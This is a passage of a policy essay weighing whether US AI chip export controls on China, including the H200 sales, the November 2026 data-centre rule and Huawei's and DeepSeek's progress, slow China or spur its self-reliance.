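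In December 2025 Trump went further and offered China the H200. Under the October 2022 rule's scoring method, the H200 scores 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4,800 and almost seven times the H20's score. The formal rule followed in January 2026. It required independent laboratories in the United States to test the chips and Chinese buyers to have procedures for screening their own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that China could receive no more than half as many chips as Nvidia sold in the United States, and that the US government would take up to 25 percent of the revenue.

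Under the new policy, US officials approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. These figures come from a House committee, as reported in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Companies had requested 3.4 million chips, so officials approved about a quarter of them.

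The US approval records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Beijing then restricted imports of the H200. By November 2026, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese permission, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The 879,000 figure is therefore poor evidence of how many chips China received, although it is a good guide to what Washington was willing to sell.

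### Minerals or Nvidia

Sahay and Mackenzie attribute the American retreat to China's minerals, as does EUISS, which says the shortages "forced" it. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was lobbying for the same chip sales during the same months, so the order of events doesn't show which pressure mattered more. Looking at who wanted each concession helps to separate the two.

Nvidia had little to gain from the US letting China buy design software again or postponing the Affiliates Rule. China wanted both, and got them in talks where American negotiators were trying to restore the flow of rare earths. Minerals explain these concessions much better than Nvidia's interests do, and the two cases are the strongest support for Sahay and Mackenzie's argument.

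The evidence is mixed on whether China's counter-controls led the US to allow H20 sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the chip's return was part of the deal on magnets. But Huang had met Trump only days earlier, and an arrangement that paid the government 15 percent of sales had obvious appeal to Trump whatever China did.

Lobbying explains the H200 decision better than minerals do. Trump announced the sales in December, after China had put its October rule on hold. In the weeks before he met Xi, when the mineral threat was at its height, Nvidia had tried to win approval for chips more advanced than the H20, and hawkish officials narrowly stopped it. If minerals had been the main cause, the bigger concession would probably have come then. Beijing also left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, which suggests it did not badly want them. Minerals may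 still have mattered indirectly, because officials who feared another cut in supply had less reason to fight Nvidia over the sale.

China's pressure probably explains why Washington dropped its newest restrictions in 2025, while Nvidia's lobbying has more to do with why it then loosened older ones. Only the first decision supports the claim that the United States lacked the power to continue with its restrictions.

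### The controls tighten again

The restrictionists kept strong support in Congress. On 21 January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict AI chip exports to China, despite White House opposition, as Roll Call (2026) reported. In April the committee approved the MATCH Act, a bill to limit China's access to chipmaking machines and their parts, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Committee approval does not make a bill law, but the 42–2 margin suggests that the restrictionists had not been defeated.

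On 31 May, sixteen days after the Beijing summit ended, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. An anonymous memo circulating in Washington had warned that Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in places like Singapore and Malaysia. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the notice restated a 2023 requirement, though some officials privately thought the administration had opened the gap itself by dropping a Biden-era rule. The notice is only modest evidence against Sahay and Mackenzie's argument, because it created no new restriction. "The Beijing Pivot" came out twelve days later and doesn't mention the notice.

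The November 2026 rule is much harder to reconcile with their verdict. Chinese companies had been getting around the chip controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop this, and BIS (2026) released it on 15 November. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence to supply any data centre, in any country, that they know will provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

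"Significant" means a total processing score above 12 million. Each H200 scores 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 chips, a small cluster for an AI company. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign fabs. It came into force on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen.

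In the first weeks after this rule tightened the US chip controls, China kept supplying gallium and germanium. Its Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the measures (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*), but a week later it extended its pause on the export ban for these metals. If China's minerals had left Washington unable to tighten the controls, the rule should have brought a quick and painful response. Beijing may be saving its response for January, when both pauses run out.

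The timing of the new rule is also evidence about Nvidia's part in the easing. Huang resigned in November over allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and the rule came within days. China's hold over rare earths had not changed since the summer, but Nvidia's influence in Washington had collapsed. One would expect this if lobbying had been holding the controls back, although the Democrats had also just won the midterm elections and the scandal had drawn attention to how many chips were leaking to China.

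Kevin Hassett, who directs Trump's National Economic Council, said on 29 November that US controls would be "tightened up" if officials confirm that some of the most advanced chips have reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

Washington has not settled on a policy. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between a deal that lets Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud firms and strict enforcement that also cancels the H200 licences. They think the most likely outcome is a "muddled path" between the two, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation keeps the United States from committing fully to enforcement. Sahay and Mackenzie's claim that China's minerals have made American escalation riskier and more expensive has held up better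 than the rest of their argument.

But the choice between a deal and strict enforcement is still open, and it would greatly affect the size of the US lead. Goujon and Reynolds estimate that under a deal, the United States would have at most seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies can use. That lead would peak in 2027 and shrink to between three and five times by 2030. With strict enforcement, they estimate that the lead would reach twelve times in 2027.

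## Whether the controls slow China or speed its self-reliance

How long an American lead lasts depends on how quickly China learns to make its own chips. Sahay and Mackenzie trace Beijing's drive for self-reliance, its policy of replacing foreign suppliers of critical goods with domestic ones, to worries about imported food and fuel and about American sanctions. China became a net importer of food in 2004 and is now the world's largest importer of both food and oil. Xi Jinping spoke about the dangers of relying on foreigners soon after he came to power, they write, but Beijing saw the extent of the threat only when the first Trump administration sanctioned the telecoms company ZTE in 2017. Sanctions on Huawei followed in 2019.

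Their date for ZTE is a year too early for the ban that cut it off from American suppliers. In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to shipping American equipment to Iran and agreed to a penalty of up to $1.19 billion, but it could still buy American parts. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and banned American companies from selling to it. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it had stopped its main operations. Trump lifted the ban that July in return for another fine.

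Sahay and Mackenzie quote Kyle Chan, who calls the ZTE case a "wake-up call for Beijing", to explain why China built its own export controls, not to make a point about chipmaking. The ZTE ban can't have started work on those controls, because China's Commerce Ministry had published a draft export control law in June 2017, ten months earlier.

They don't say there whether American controls have slowed China's chip industry or helped it. The best clue to their view is Sahay's 2023 interview with Denvir, in which he doubted that China's growth depended on American technology. He seems to expect the controls to provoke China more than they hold it back.

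Worry about food and fuel helps explain China's general wish for self-reliance, but its bill for imported chips gave it a more direct reason to want its own. In 2021 it spent about $430 billion on them, compared with less than $260 billion on imported crude oil.

### Three claims about the controls

People who say that the controls have backfired often run together three claims:

1. The controls slow China now, because its companies have fewer or worse chips than they would otherwise have.
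2. The controls make China try harder to build its own industry.
3. The controls leave China stronger in the end than it would have been without them.

The controls can slow China while making it try harder to supply itself. Suppose a fab in Shanghai wants twenty etching machines from Lam Research, and Washington refuses the licence. The fab buys Chinese machines instead, which break down more often and ruin more chips, so it produces less this year. But the Chinese toolmaker has made twenty sales it would otherwise have lost, and the fab's engineers now tell it what to fix. China ends up stronger only if the resulting improvements eventually outweigh the lost output and wouldn't have happened without the controls.

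Some of China's self-reliance efforts would have happened without the controls. In 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls, Beijing set up a national chip fund that raised about 139 billion yuan, or $22 billion. A commentary posted by Tufts University argues that blaming the controls for China's goal of self-sufficiency "gets the chronology backward", because Xi and other leaders had stated that goal repeatedly since at least 2014. It adds that nobody has explained why the controls would make Chinese policy more effective.

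One explanation is that the controls changed companies' priorities, even if the government's stayed the same. A Chinese phone maker or fab used to buy the best parts it could get, which were usually foreign, so subsidised Chinese suppliers struggled to find demanding customers. In a Hoover Institution interview, Glenn Tiffert lists reliance on foreign firms, corruption and a lack of talent among the reasons China's huge subsidies achieved so little. He thinks American controls could unintentionally help China become self-sufficient in the long run.

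When the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, many Chinese technology firms saw for the first time how a single chip could become a barrier they couldn't get around, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026).

An even older precedent dates from the early 2000s, when the United States tried to restrict China's access to fast processors and officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind". According to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, one result was that China tried harder to build its own chip industry. So the claim that controls make China try harder is well supported, but the October 2022 rules intensified an effort already under way.

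### How far behind Huawei is

Huawei's AI chips offer some of the best evidence that controls slow China. Chris McGuire recounts their history in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, so he is judging a policy he helped to run. In 2019 Huawei designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, and TSMC made it. In 2020 Washington used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei's engineers could still design good chips, but the company had lost access to the factories that could make them. McGuire says Huawei then made no AI chips until 2024, and that its 2024 chip was substantially worse.

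Huawei now relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and outsiders disagree widely about how many chips it gets. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while others thought it could make millions. Bloomberg reported a plan for 600,000 in 2026, double the previous year's output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. The research group Epoch AI has a much higher figure for 2026. Its estimate is 1.5 million, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

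McGuire explains why the estimates can diverge even when analysts agree on the size of SMIC's factories. An analyst estimates the number of usable AI processors by multiplying the number of advanced processors SMIC prints by three shares: the share it prints for AI rather than phones, the share that work, and the share that survive packaging. McGuire's generous guesses are 50, 30 and 75 percent, and his pessimistic ones are 25, 10 and 50 percent. If SMIC printed 10 million processors a year, the generous guesses would give 1,125,000 usable AI processors, nine times the 125,000 that the pessimistic ones would give.

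Estimates of Huawei's output also depend on what an analyst counts. Each Ascend 910C contains two processors, so counting processors instead of chips doubles the figure. Many of the processors in earlier Ascend chips were made by TSMC and obtained illegally, so sales of those chips don't measure what SMIC can produce.

Memory is another limit. The newsletter *Retreats In The Chip War* describes China's supply of high-bandwidth memory as a tighter constraint than its supply of processors. Huawei responded to this constraint by developing its own high-bandwidth memory, which it announced in September 2025 for the Ascend 950, its main AI chip for 2026.

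SMIC also has no EUV lithography machines, so it can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC. Huawei tries to compensate by making bigger chips and wiring thousands of them together, with plans for systems of 8,192 chips. It also plans to stack processors, but its AI chips won't have this until 2030, about two years after Nvidia's are expected to.

Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and a seventh that of the newer B300. Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, so its total output of computing power will be roughly 4% of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

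These estimates support part of what McGuire said in 2025. He noted that Huawei's plans showed no chip better than the 910C until the end of 2027. Epoch AI rates the 910C at 0.76 of an H100, so the newer 950 looks weaker, although the comparison depends on the number format the chips use. McGuire also treated 600,000 chips as a reasonable figure for 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate is two and a half times as high.

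Satellite images also provide evidence of the gap in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which chips were inside. They concluded that the site has about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

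### What DeepSeek proves

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower cost. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in one day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) presents DeepSeek's R1 as a "catch-22" in which the controls failed either way. If the ban worked, DeepSeek showed that China can innovate without American chips, and if DeepSeek got hold of banned chips, the ban was ineffectual. Phenomenal World also publishes The Polycrisis, but the essay isn't labelled as part of that column, so it is not evidence of Sahay's own view.

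The dilemma leaves out the possibility that DeepSeek used American chips it had bought legally. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023 because, like the A800, it had slower chip-to-chip connections. According to The Republic of Agora, the Commerce Department concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that DeepSeek bought most of its training chips while they were legal, and that the controls began to have a real effect only in October 2023. R1 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 limits were badly drawn, but it doesn't tell us much about the effects of a ban that keeps such chips out of China.

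DeepSeek may also have had smuggled chips. A House committee concluded that it bought restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. But even when some chips get through, a ban can slow a company down by making them scarcer and more expensive. DeepSeek's chief executive has called access to computing power the company's main obstacle. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes the Biden administration's aim as slowing China's development of advanced AI, which is easier than stopping it.

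*Great Power Antinomies* is more persuasive when it suggests that the restrictions spurred innovation. DeepSeek had good reason to get as much as possible out of each chip. But it published many of its methods, so American laboratories could use them too. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, two laboratories that adopt it can both train twice as much as before, and the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times the capacity.

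DeepSeek has since given much better evidence that China is replacing American chips. On 1 December 2026 it released the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling substantial user traffic. In a two-hour sample, half of all requests began receiving an answer within 277 milliseconds, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The software is for inference, or running a finished model, which is less demanding than training a new one. It also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek hasn't given up on American hardware.

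According to Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, DeepSeek benefits from working with Huawei because it can't buy the computing power it needs, and Huawei benefits because it has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove that its chips can train and run the best models. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. One of Nvidia's great advantages is that programmers have spent years writing software for its chips. By making those chips hard to get, the controls gave some of China's best engineers a reason to write software for Huawei's chips.

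China's best models are much closer to the American frontier than its chips are. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at three to six months, widening to nine as the restrictions tightened in November 2026. This is one commentator's estimate, but he plausibly attributes the smaller earlier gap to Chinese companies using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting others in foreign data centres, and training their models on the outputs of American ones.

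The rented chips alone gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). If each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips has half the power of an H100, its output for the year equals only 750,000 H100s. China's success with models therefore depends heavily on American hardware, and shows little about how its companies would do without it. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres should make this easier to judge. If the controls slow China as much as their supporters think, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year or two.

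### Will China end up stronger?

Many critics stop short of saying that the controls will leave China stronger. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a September CSIS report, that the controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wants Washington to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. On this view, a delay is valuable only if the United States uses it well.

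In *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), Imran Khalid is more pessimistic about the controls. He points to Chinese chipmaking equipment companies, which have matured faster than seemed plausible a few years ago. These companies probably gained the most from the controls, since Chinese fabs that lost access to American machines had to buy from them.

McGuire replies that trying harder won't be enough. He expected Nvidia to make seven or eight million chips in 2027, the best of them 26 times as powerful as Huawei's best. Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match that. Even with his generous guesses about SMIC, making them would take 11 million wafers, the silicon discs on which fabs make chips, and TSMC produces only 17 million a year for all its customers. McGuire considers EUV machines the hardest thing for China to copy. His calculation is a strong argument about 2027, but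 it doesn't establish that China will still be behind in 2035.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted to sell China more chips, on the theory that this would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the same argument in July 2025, saying the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted". Chinese officials were so angry that they told companies not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later a regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. Beijing later held back the more powerful H200 too. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported, Emily Harding of CSIS said that some American policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back China's own industry.

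This is good evidence that selling chips no longer weakens China's drive for self-reliance, but it doesn't show that selling them would never have worked. By 2025 Beijing had seen the US cut off ZTE and Huawei, so it would want alternatives even when the US offered to sell chips again.

Rhodium Group estimated the American lead in AI computing power in 2030 under a deal and under strict enforcement, assuming either slow or fast growth in Chinese chip production. We can use these estimates to calculate roughly how badly the controls would have to backfire.

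| American policy | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A deal that lets China rent American computing power | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement of the controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If strict enforcement spurred China to expand production quickly instead of slowly, the American lead would be fivefold, the same as under a deal with slow growth. On these numbers, strict controls would leave China relatively stronger in 2030 only if they sped up its production by more than the difference between Rhodium's slow and fast cases.

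The claim that the controls will backfire is more plausible over the longer term. There are already reports of a Chinese EUV prototype, which McGuire discusses in CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, although Somala and Bye don't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If Chinese companies then build good machines in large numbers, SMIC will be able to make much denser chips, and the United States and its allies will lose their most important chokepoint.
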